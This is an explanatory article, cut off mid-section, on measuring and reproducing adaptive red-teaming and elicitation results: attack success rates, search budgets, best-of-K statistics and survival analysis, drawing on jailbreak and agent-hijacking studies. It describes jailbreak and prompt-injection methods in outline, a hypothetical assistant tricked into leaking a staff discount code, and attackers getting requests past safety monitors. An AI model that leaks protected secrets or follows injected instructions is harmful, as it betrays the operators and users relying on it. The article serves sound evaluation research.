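# Reproducibility Standards for Adaptive Red-Teaming and Capability Elicitation Results

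## What is an adaptive red-teaming or elicitation result, and what does reproducing it mean?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail. The failure may be an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, or an action that an outsider tricks the model into taking. Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples). Developers do both before they release a model, government institutes do both from outside, and academic groups publish new attack methods with their success rates.

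Much of this work is adaptive search, in which a person or program chooses each new attempt based on the model's earlier responses. A fixed test suite, by contrast, is a set of items chosen in advance and given unchanged to every model. Scores on a fixed suite are fairly easy to check because anyone with the items can run them again. An adaptive result is harder to check because the test was a process that ran for a while under somebody's control and then stopped.

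### One search, followed through three attempts

Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking assistant on top of a language model, with an instruction never to reveal the staff discount code. A tester wants to find out whether a guest could get the code anyway. The target model is everything under test, including the language model, the hotel's instruction, the sampling settings and any filter on the replies. If the hotel adds a filter, the target changes even though its name stays the same. The same can happen if the language model's provider serves one named version from several checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) over time.

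The tester uses an attacker model, a second language model, to write and revise the attempts. Its first attempt is a plain request for the code. The assistant declines and mentions that the code is for staff. A judge then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the judge is a third model with written criteria, but it could be a person or a crude rule such as a search for refusal phrases. The judge marks a failure. The attacker model receives the refusal and writes a second attempt around the reason the assistant gave. The assistant declines again and adds that the code changes every month. The judge marks another failure. The third attempt uses that detail, the assistant gives the code, the judge marks a success, and the search ends.

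The search ends there because the tester had set a stopping rule beforehand, which was to stop at the first success or after ten attempts, whichever came first. The ten attempts are the most easily counted part of the search budget, which also includes tokens, money, compute and expert hours. If the tester spent two days tuning the attacker model's instructions, "three attempts" understates the effort behind the success. Both models also pick their words partly at random. A program's seed is the number that fixes its pseudo-random choices, and a tester who did not record it may be unable to reproduce the run even with all the other information.

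An elicitation search works in much the same way, with a hard programming task in place of the discount code. Somebody tries a prompt, sees where the model went wrong, changes the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, also called a harness), tries again, and at some point stops.

Published searches have these parts too, but their values can be very different even when the method has the same name. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran a well-known jailbreak method, in which an attacker model revises prompts to get a target model to give a response it would otherwise refuse. The attacker was the open-weight model Vicuna-13B, and the judge during the search was Qwen3-30B. The search allowed three streams (sequences of revisions, each informed by the attempts before it) of up to three rounds, with early stopping,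 so it could draw at most nine responses from the target. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) ran the same method with Mixtral as the attacker and thirty streams of up to three rounds, for at most ninety responses.

The choice of attacker model can matter just as much. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic's alignment researchers in which one model invents test scenarios and another conducts them with the target. The researchers had four models conduct the same scenarios. For one trait planted in the target through its instructions, the gap between the altered model and the ordinary one was about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the scenarios, and about six points with the other conductors. A team that used only GPT-5 might have reported that the trait was barely there.

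### Why two models never sit the same test

If the tester points the same search at a rival hotel's assistant, attempt one is the same. The rival assistant words its refusal differently, so the attacker model writes a different attempt two, and from then on the two conversations share little except the goal. Score differences on a fixed suite come from the models and from chance, but in an adaptive search the content and number of attempts also depend on the target. When Chao and colleagues ran the method just described, it met 69% of its goals on Vicuna with an average of 34 queries. On Llama 2, an early open-weight model from Meta, it met none with an average of 88, close to the query limit.

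Going back to fixed suites could greatly understate how vulnerable a model is, as an experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, shows. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, deals with attacks that hide malicious instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while it works. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public set of simulated office tasks. The strongest existing baseline attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this particular model on a random subset of the tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time. The 11% was a fair measure of how the model copes with known attacks,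 but real attackers are free to look for new ones.

### Existence proofs and rates

The hotel tester can report either an existence proof or a rate. "The assistant gave out the code" is an existence proof, and one transcript is enough to show that the failure is possible. "Guests can get such secrets 40% of the time" is a rate, which a single transcript can't support. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but leaves open how consistently the attack works and how much effort it takes.

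The usual rate is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated number of attempts per goal. For n goals and at most K attempts at each:

ASR(J, K) = (number of goals for which judge J passes at least one response within K attempts) / n

An attack success rate (ASR) is incomplete without the judge and the number of attempts, because both are part of the quantity being measured. Suppose a tester tries to extract fifty secrets and gets four on the first attempt and twenty within ten attempts. The same search then gives a one-shot rate (success on a single attempt) of 8% and a best-of-10 rate (success on at least one of ten) of 40%. The general form is best-of-K, and the rate cannot fall as K grows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is a little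 misleading, because it sounds like the share of attacks that work, while researchers generally report the share of goals achieved.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that produced both kinds of finding. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. That existence proof is the same for all 13 models, so it doesn't help a customer choose between them, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply from model to model.

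Existence proofs and rates need different documentation. For an existence proof, a checker needs the exact input, the exact target (checkpoint, settings, safeguards), the response, and the criterion that makes the response a failure. How the tester found the input hardly matters, since a lucky guess proves as much as weeks of work. For a rate, the search history is most of the evidence. The checker needs to know where the goals came from, who or what wrote the attempts, how many attempts each goal received, and when the search stopped. They also need to know which goals the search failed to meet, though these would add nothing to an existence proof.

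Chouldechova and colleagues argue that anyone reporting an attack success rate (ASR) should specify three things: the criterion for success, the population of goals from which the tested goals were drawn, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without these, they argue, comparing two ASRs can be like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Their literature review found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the code released with papers often left out the computation. They could not always fix these problems afterwards, and they ran new experiments for their own case study because the data others had logged were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that only aims to find examples, which they consider legitimate.

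The same distinction applies to elicitation. One run in which a model completes a difficult task shows that the model can do it, at least with that scaffold. A score of 30% across a hundred tasks is a rate, so it depends on the budget and the judge.

### What it means to reproduce such a result

Science already has terms for this, but their meanings aren't stable. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. The computing society ACM makes a similar distinction for its badges in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), where another team reproduces a result using the original authors' materials and replicates it using materials it built independently. ACM used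 the two words the other way round before 2020, so older computing papers may do the same.

Adaptive search fits these definitions awkwardly. Its data are the attempts that the procedure generates, so a team that reruns the original code also gathers new data. It is more useful to ask exactly what a team reruns.

The easiest way to reproduce a result is a replay, which means sending a model an attack already found, unchanged. In the hotel case, somebody resends the three messages and looks for the code in the reply. A replay checks the output, so it suits an existence proof. A single failed replay is weak evidence against the original result, because the target may answer differently by chance or the provider may have changed the checkpoint. A successful replay gives almost no information about a success rate, since the attack was archived because it once worked. Success with the same attack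 on a different model is called transfer.

Replays against a changed target are easy to overinterpret. Chao and colleagues report a gradient-based attack (one that uses the model's internal gradients to search for an effective string) that succeeded on 80% of goals against Vicuna. When they sent the same strings to Vicuna behind a filter that blocks improbable text, 3% worked. They note that such replays give only a lower bound on what an attack tailored to the filter might achieve.

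A fresh search means running the whole procedure again, on the same model or a new one. The new search will probably find different attacks, but it still reproduces the result if the share of goals met is close to the original, allowing for chance. Gupta and colleagues take this approach with their tool, Bloom. Two runs from one configuration produce different scenarios and conversations, so they repeat each suite of 100 conversations three times and report the spread of the resulting rates, which they generally find small. They also ask users to cite every figure together with its configuration file, which they call the "seed" even though it does not fix the random choices. Bloom also has a static mode for cases where every model must see identical prompts, which amounts to a fixed test suite.

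Replication by another team, with its own attacker model, goals and judge, checks the conclusion. The numbers will not match and need not, but if the first team found that model A resists better than model B, the second team should too. Gupta and colleagues attempted something close to this with Bloom. Anthropic had published a comparison of how strongly four Claude models favour themselves when they judge options that include their own, and Bloom ranked the models in the same order with different absolute figures. This is a weak replication because both evaluations come from the same company and the Bloom team modelled its example conversations on the earlier one.

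A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, if a developer trains its next model on the archived attacks, every replayed attack may fail while a new search still achieves as many attack goals as before.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to standardise these evaluations. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that earlier papers on automated red-teaming used at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups, making their results essentially incomparable. One neglected setting was the length of the target's reply, which could change the ASR by up to 30% with the phrase-matching judges then in use. *HarmBench* fixes this length at 512 tokens and gives all methods the same 510 harmful behaviours to elicit. The attack method generates test cases for each behaviour, the target responds with its randomness switched off, and a classifier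 trained for the purpose scores the responses. The paper uses this pipeline to compare 18 methods across 33 models and defences.

The response and scoring steps are the same for all methods, but each method has its own way of generating test cases, which is where the search happens.

JailbreakBench followed with 100 misuse goals, a fixed judge, and a public archive that makes replay simple by storing each attack prompt with its responses and the number of queries used. Chao and colleagues standardised the evaluation of defences "but not attack implementations", because a good attack should differ from one defence to the next, and they put no limits on the settings of submitted attacks. This choice is defensible, since a compulsory search procedure would soon become another known attack for developers to train against, but it lets attackers set their own budgets. On Vicuna, the average ranged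 from 2 queries per goal for one method to 256,000 for another, and the figure of 2 excludes the queries used to prepare that method's template and starting point.

HarmBench reported a 31.8% success rate for the gradient-based attack against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, while JailbreakBench reported 3% against the same model. JailbreakBench attributes its lower figures mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge. Success rates can be compared within each benchmark's own table, but few comparisons outside it are valid.

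The budget problem has persisted after both. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that take several turns of conversation, runs each attack once with the settings from its original paper, which allow up to 50 interactions, and once under a tighter limit common to all attacks. It concludes that for methods that depend heavily on search, the ASR partly measures how much searching the attack was allowed to do.

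## How much of a success rate comes from the search budget?

The simplest search has no method at all. Suppose the hotel tester sends the booking assistant the same plain request for the discount code over and over, in a new conversation each time. The assistant picks its words partly at random, so there is some chance p that it gives the code on any one attempt, and a chance 1 − p that it doesn't. If the attempts are independent, the chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K. In every other case the tester gets the code at least once, so:

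best-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the tester has about a 10% chance of getting the code within ten attempts and about a 63% chance within a hundred, even though the assistant and the request are the same.

Published rates cover many goals, and p varies from goal to goal. For n goals, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the separate best-of-K chances:

ASR(K) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

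Putting the average p into the one-goal formula instead of summing over goals gives the wrong answer whenever p differs between goals. For example, suppose two assistants each hold 100 secrets. The uniform assistant has a 1% chance per attempt of leaking each secret. The patchy assistant has a 5% chance per attempt of leaking each of 20 secrets and never leaks the other 80. Both have a one-shot rate of 1%, so testing each secret once wouldn't distinguish them.

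| Attempts per goal | Uniform assistant (100 goals at 1%) | Patchy assistant (20 goals at 5%, 80 at 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 20% |

With a hundred attempts at each secret, both assistants leak about 100 times in total. The patchy assistant's leaks all come from the same 20 secrets, about five from each, and each secret counts only once toward the ASR, however often it leaks. For a given average p, variation between goals can only lower the best-of-K rate, so any error in the shortcut is an overestimate.

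Applying the formula goal by goal, with each goal's p estimated as the share of several attempts that succeed, tends to give too low a rate instead. A goal with a true p of 0.5% will show no successes in 100 attempts about 60% of the time, and the formula then gives it a zero chance of success at any number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful goals, predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts, and compared the prediction with the measured rate. Across twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge, the goal-by-goal estimate missed by 12 percentage points on average. It was too low in eleven of them and exact in the twelfth, where the rate was already 100%.

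### When two rates estimate different quantities

Chouldechova and colleagues' call to specify the success criterion, the goals and the attacker's conditions follows from the statistical distinction between estimands and estimates. An estimand is the quantity a researcher wants to know about a whole population, and an estimate is the number a particular experiment gives for it, such as a reported ASR. They argue that two ASRs support a conclusion about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. The estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must measure its own estimand accurately, which is measurement validity. Confidence intervals don't secure either condition, because they only account for random variation in the sample. If an experiment measures the wrong quantity, a larger sample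 only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise.

Their main example comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a well-known gradient-based attack. Huang's method leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The gradient-based attack spent 500 steps optimising a string for each request, but then drew only one reply. The comparison is therefore, in effect, between a best-of-392 rate and a single-attempt rate. By the formula above, a request with only a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the gradient-based attack 392 chances,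 using the strings it produced along the way. They show that these two numbers can't establish the ranking, but not that the ranking would reverse.

They then reran Huang's experiment to test whether the sampling settings themselves mattered, drawing 49 replies per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The table above, read from right to left, shows why. Higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely for those requests. The average therefore barely changed. On the 7B chat model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so there the settings seem to have had some effect of their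 own.

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 chances per request, but for their baseline they sent the unmodified request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best method scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

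This is good evidence that comparing a best-of-50 attack with a one-shot baseline makes the attack look more effective than it is, but the 83% calls for caution. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu's. They expect the two judges to agree on most replies but did not test this. Temperature 2.0 is also twice the highest value in Huang's original experiment, and Llama 2 is an old model.

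Some of the requests also weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly break the policy on which Chu had based them in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be plainly acceptable in two. In Chu's own data, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the 160 requests on a single unmodified attempt. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. This is a failure of measurement validity, which a judge that errs more often on one model than another would also cause.

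Papers can use the same label for different best-of-K rates. In Chu's paper, "Top-1 ASR" means the share of goals that at least one variant of an attack achieves. Yu and colleagues, in a paper on an automated attack, use it for the success rate of the single best prompt template. If one template works on half the goals and a second works on the other half, Chu's version gives 100% and Yu's gives 50%. Both rates tend to rise as researchers try more templates, so the number of templates is also part of the search budget.

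### The power law for repeated attempts

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made repeated attempts an object of study in their own right. Their method makes small random changes to the surface of a request, such as its capitalisation, and keeps resubmitting until something works. They found a regular pattern across many models. Writing N for the number of attempts, the negative logarithm of the ASR fell roughly as a power of N:

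−log ASR(N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a tester could measure the start of the line and extend it. But the law only described curves. Feng and colleagues point out that the slope differed substantially between combinations of attack, target and judge, and that nobody could know it in advance.

Feng and colleagues have since derived the pattern from the spread in p. For a single goal, the chance of total failure shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. With a mixture of goals, the easy ones are met early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so progress slows. Feng and colleagues assume that the goals' success chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of goals still unmet is then approximately a constant times N^(−α). When the ASR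 is close to 100%, this reduces to the form that Hughes and colleagues had fitted. The power law can therefore arise without any special property of the attack, whenever goals differ in difficulty in roughly this way.

The derivation also gives a way to predict a large search from a small one. If a tester has measured the ASR after n attempts per goal and estimated α from the goal-level counts, then:

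ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

For instance, if 100 attempts give a 60% success rate and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% at 1,000 attempts. In the test described earlier, the goal-by-goal estimate was off by 12 points, while the formula's estimate was off by 1.7 points.

The method assumes a beta distribution, which gives every goal some chance of success above zero, so the predicted curve always climbs towards 100%. The formula therefore can't represent the patchy assistant, which would stop at 20% however long the search ran. Feng and colleagues checked predictions up to 1,000 attempts on two target models, so claims about a million attempts would rest on the shape of the curve alone. The method also assumes independent attempts, which excludes searches that learn from earlier replies.

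N also means little without a description of what changes between attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of using a hundred attempts per goal on Llama 3.1 8B behind the same defence. One way of rewriting requests raised the ASR from 4.7% on the first attempt to 67.0% after a hundred. Random changes to individual characters raised it by three percentage points over the same number of attempts.

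### Does adapting beat repeating?

An adaptive search should in principle use its attempts better than blind repetition, since each attempt can build on the last reply. Papers that introduce adaptive attacks have often left the size of this advantage untested.

*MT-JailBench* gave each of five attacks a limited budget of at most ten interactions with the target and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table describes what each attack can do with spare budget and gives the percentage of 159 goals it met on two of the four target models.

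| What the attack does | GPT-4o, original budget | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, original budget | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one strategy, writing each turn after seeing the last reply | 74.2 | 79.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Follows one strategy, with turns planned beforehand | 86.8 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| Backtracks repeatedly when a conversation stalls | 92.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 45.9 |
| Restarts with a different strategy | 87.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 31.8 |
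| Switches between several planned conversations | 64.8 | 30.8 | 35.2 | 15.1 |

In the limited setting, the two attacks that keep to one strategy lost less than eight points on all four models, while the three that can backtrack, restart or switch strategies lost between 12 and 36. Results can be compared along a row of the table but not down a column, because each attack kept its own judge and some judges were far more lenient than others. The limited setting also changed three things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of restarts from that of total interactions. The first attack did five points better on GPT-4o with less budget, which probably reflects chance variation between runs or the different retry rule, since a smaller search should not make an attack stronger.

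In a separate experiment, the same team compared a large pool of prepared strategies with repeated runs of one fixed strategy that varied only in its random wording. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The pool's success rate rose more slowly but ended at about the same level.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a more direct test. The team was developing monitors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them with an adaptive attacker, a model that had up to ten turns to get a request past the monitor and obtain a harmful answer. At each turn, the attacker saw its earlier attempts and whether each had bypassed the monitor and succeeded against the target. The team ran this on 100 requests, 20 times each with different seeds.

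For comparison, they calculated how often the attacker would have succeeded by simply repeating its first turn. If M of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, the chance of at least one success in T independent repeats is 1 − (1 − M/20)^T. A request that succeeded on the first turn in four of the 20 runs therefore has a ten-turn baseline of 89%. Summed over all 100 requests, repeating the first turn beat the adaptive procedure at every length from two to ten turns. If anything, the comparison understates repetition's success, because this same goal-by-goal estimate tends to be too low.

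The team then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions. This raised its one-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but repeating the first turn still worked better than using adaptive turns. Only one variant did better than repetition, and the gain was negligible. In that variant, the attacker also saw three randomly chosen successes and failures from other runs. The team dropped the adaptive turns and used a single turn for their main results. They note that this does not contradict the paper that introduced the iterative attack they copied, because that paper never compared the attack with repeating its first step.

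That result covers one attacker design in one domain, and other evidence is less discouraging for adaptation. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks at the same number of calls to the target, including the random-change method of Hughes and colleagues and an adaptive tree search, in which an attacker model explores a branching tree of prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search had the higher success rate after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but the random changes had the higher rate after a hundred (96.0% to 91.5%). At a hundred calls, the random changes led by more than 30 points on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, while the tree search led by about as much on GPT-4o.

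He and colleagues also tested newer models with a budget of 20 calls, using different goals and a stricter judge. The tree search met 50% of goals on GPT-5, compared with 7% for the random changes, and 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 12%. Adaptation seems to help most when calls are scarce and the target resists random changes. It can add nothing when calls are plentiful, and researchers can only tell which case applies by running the comparison.

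### What counts as budget

All these comparisons give each attack the same number of calls to the target model. He and colleagues give practical reasons for this choice. Every attack without access to a model's internals has to call the target, but only some use an attacker model or an automatic judge during the search. Evaluators can also count the calls exactly. Real attackers have a limited supply of calls too, because providers limit how fast an account may send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones.

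A query budget still needs rules for what counts as a query. *Fair ASR* counts every reply that the target generates as one call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies that the attack collects while warming up. A single request that returns ten alternative replies therefore counts as ten calls. Without such rules, two attacks can both be reported as using "20 queries" even though one collected far more output than the other.

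Methods that make the same number of target calls can differ greatly in how much other work they do. With 20 target calls per goal, the random-change method used no attacker model, while the tree search averaged about 50 attacker calls per goal. Another adaptive attack had the highest average ASR in the main comparison and needed only about four target calls per goal, because it rewrote prompts many times before sending one. That low number suits an attacker who fears losing an account, but an evaluator who runs the attacker model on rented hardware may prefer a method that sends more prompts and rewrites less.

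The number of tokens per call also varies. He et al. allowed ordinary models up to 1,024 tokens of output per call and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, up to 3,072. Conversations add to the variation because the model processes the whole exchange again at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the target processes 27,500 tokens in a ten-turn conversation and 5,000 in ten separate exchanges, although both count as ten calls.

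*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success against the mean number of tokens per query, running each attack at the budget from its own paper. Some attacks with high success rates used far more tokens than others that did nearly as well. The number of tokens alone does not determine what an attack costs, because a token from a large commercial model costs more than one from a small open model running locally.

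Other researchers measure the total computation by adding up the floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, used by the target, attacker and judge models. He and colleagues object that providers of closed models don't disclose the figures needed to calculate this total. They also argue that it combines resources an attacker can't substitute for one another. For example, an attacker with spare computing power at home still can't make more calls from a suspended account.

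Expert time is the hardest part of a search budget to see. In the *Fair ASR* comparison, one set of eight hand-written templates met 90.7% of goals on average, with at most eight target calls per goal and no attacker model. That call count excludes the time people spent writing the templates. Counting turns likewise misses the work of improving the Gemini team's attacker instructions, which raised the one-turn success rate by six points. He and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol leaves out manual development, tokens and prices.

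Papers that use the same unit may count and average it differently. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its method. That figure includes calls to the target and a helper model but not the judges, and covers only successful attacks. *Fair ASR* counts only target calls and averages over all goals, counting each failure as the full budget.

Suppose an attack achieves five of ten goals after four calls each and spends 20 calls on each of the other five without success. The average is 4 calls over the successes and 12 over all goals. Dividing all 120 calls by the five successes gives 24. Each figure is reasonable for some purpose, but a reader who sees "average queries" in a table needs to know which one it is.

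### The success-versus-budget curve and the matched baseline

He and colleagues recommend reporting the ASR as a curve, at every budget from one call up to the maximum. This takes almost no extra work for a search that stops at its first success, because the tester only has to record the number of the successful call for each goal. The curve also prevents misleading comparisons like the one between the tree search and the random changes on Llama 3.1 8B, where the method with the higher ASR at five calls has the lower ASR at a hundred.

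*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports an attack's success rate at budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 target calls. Averaged over five open models, the rate was 84.4% at ten calls and 86.8% at forty, so further searching added little. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 14% at five calls to 31% at forty. The forty-call results alone would show that Claude Haiku 5.5 is harder to attack, but not that the success rate on it was still rising with longer searches. When the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final figure depends on the tester's budget as much as on the model.

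When attempts are independent and the tester keeps all of them, there is a better way to draw the curve. For a goal with c successes in n stored attempts, the chance that a random selection of K attempts contains at least one success is:

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With five successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 42%. The order of the successes doesn't affect the estimate. Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed this estimator to measure how often at least one of K programs written by a model solves a task, so it applies to capability elicitation as well. It can't give estimates for more attempts than were stored, and it doesn't work for adaptive searches, in which each attempt depends on the earlier ones.

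A curve for the attack also needs a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any paper claiming a best-of-K success rate show that its method clearly beats K samples of replies to the unmodified request. For a stronger comparison, they suggest randomly changing the request each time, as Hughes and colleagues did. The baseline should use the same goals, target settings, judge and number of target calls as the attack. Kramár and colleagues used a different baseline, which repeats the first step of the search. Resampling the plain request measures how much the whole attack adds, while repeating the first step isolates the contribution of adaptation. An adaptive method with a good opening prompt and useless revisions could easily beat the plain request but not the repeated first step.

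Two settings can make the resampling baseline misleadingly weak. At temperature 0, the target gives almost the same reply every time, so 50 samples add little to the first, and the baseline has to vary the request instead. With live abuse detection, a provider may suspend an account long before it has sent the same harmful request 50 times, so an attack that beats resampling may only be better at avoiding detection. A fair report therefore has to state the temperature and whether account-level abuse detection was active.

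## What does it show when a search stops?

A search budget sets the longest a search may run, but many searches end sooner. A search can stop because it succeeds, because the budget runs out, or because the tester sees no point in continuing. Each of these endings affects the reported number differently.

Stopping at the first success is common. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone has asked whether a user could do something with it. Stopping there also makes estimates of the success rate too high on average. If the hotel assistant reveals the discount code on the fourth attempt, a natural estimate of the chance per attempt is one in four. For a request that works 10% of the time, such estimates average about 26% over many searches, because every search that succeeds on the first attempt counts as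 100%. Dividing total successes by total attempts across all the searches removes most of the error.

A search that uses up a budget of K attempts, set beforehand, counts as a failure at K. If the tester allows ten more attempts whenever the assistant seems about to yield, K is no longer the search's actual budget. Searches that the tester gives up on are the hardest to interpret, because testers tend to abandon the goals that look hopeless.

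### Searches that never succeed

Statisticians call an unsuccessful search censored, because the tester knows only that reaching the goal takes more attempts than were made. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the trial ends, and survival analysis was designed to handle it.

Suppose the hotel tester pursues ten secrets with a limit of ten attempts each. Three searches succeed, on attempts 2, 4 and 7. The tester abandons two others after five attempts, and the remaining five reach the limit. Averaging the successes gives 4.3 attempts, which describes only the easy secrets. Averaging the attempts made in all ten searches gives 7.3, which is still lower than the average number needed to succeed, because the seven unsuccessful searches would all have needed more attempts. The true average depends on how many more, which can't be determined from these data.

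The Kaplan–Meier estimator estimates the share of searches that succeed within a given number of attempts, counting each search for as long as it ran. At attempt 2, ten searches are running and one succeeds, which leaves 90% unsuccessful. At attempt 4, one of nine succeeds, which leaves 80%. By attempt 7, the tester has abandoned two searches, so one success among the remaining six leaves 80% × 5/6, or 67%. The estimated success rate within ten attempts is 33%. Treating the abandoned searches as if they had failed all ten attempts would give 30%, and deleting them would give 38%. The 33% estimate is right only if the abandoned secrets were no harder than the ones the tester kept working on. If the tester gave up on secrets that looked hopeless and really were, the estimate is too high.

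*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) applies survival analysis to agents that an automated attacker tries to draw into harmful tasks over several turns. The attacker had up to ten strategies for each of 176 prompts and stopped at the first success. Prompts with no success were treated as censored at ten. Because all the censoring happens at the same point, the Kaplan–Meier curve is equivalent to the success-versus-budget curve, but survival analysis adds a way to summarise and compare such curves. The paper's summary number is the sum of the success rates after one strategy, two strategies and so on up to ten. If two agents each give in on half the prompts, one always to the first strategy and the other always to the tenth, they have the same final ASR but score 5 and 0.5. The sum uses no data beyond the tenth strategy, so it requires no guess about what a longer search would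 find.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many replies a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. Ten replies per prompt will almost never reveal a one-in-a-million failure, and a predictor trained on such data may put the risk at zero. They calculate a lower bound on the count, rather than an estimate of it, that should hold for, say, 90% of new prompts. The guarantee holds even if replies to the same prompt depend on each other, as they do in a jailbreak conversation, but the tester must set the number of attempts without looking at the replies. The tester can plan more attempts for some prompts based on their wording, but cannot end a run early because the replies are discouraging.

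When effort is measured in expert hours, even the number of hours is an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the hours spent in one red-teaming programme by counting the time intervals in which a participant sent at least one query. It chose the interval length to match participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

### What a clean record supports

Now suppose the tester sends the same request 300 times, each time in a new conversation, and the code never comes out. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single refusal does not rule out a harmful reply under repeated sampling, and 300 refusals don't quite rule it out either. If the chance per attempt is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

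upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300 the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't exclude a rate just under 1%. At that rate, by the best-of-K formula, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. Together, the two formulas imply that after n clean attempts, the chance of at least one success in K more could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(K/n). After 100 clean attempts, the chance of a success in the next 100 could therefore be as high as 95%. The tester needs about 2,850 clean attempts to bring that figure below 10%. If the 300 attempts cover 300 different secrets, the bound applies to the average success rate over secrets, and the rate for a few of them could be much higher than 1%.

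The calculation requires independent attempts, but each attempt in an adaptive search depends on the last reply, so 300 attempts may all explore one dead end. The tester can repeat the whole search independently, so each search counts as one trial. Ten fresh searches of thirty attempts each are therefore ten trials, and if all ten fail, the upper bound on the chance that another such search succeeds is 26%. For a single failed search of 300 attempts, the bound is 95%.

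Even many independent searches would bound only the success rate of this tester's procedure, and a real attacker uses a different one. CAISI's red-teamers did far better with attacks written for one agent than with existing attacks, and they could not have predicted this from repeating the existing ones, however many times they did so.

### Kaur's analysis of null results

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable one. In most of the examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

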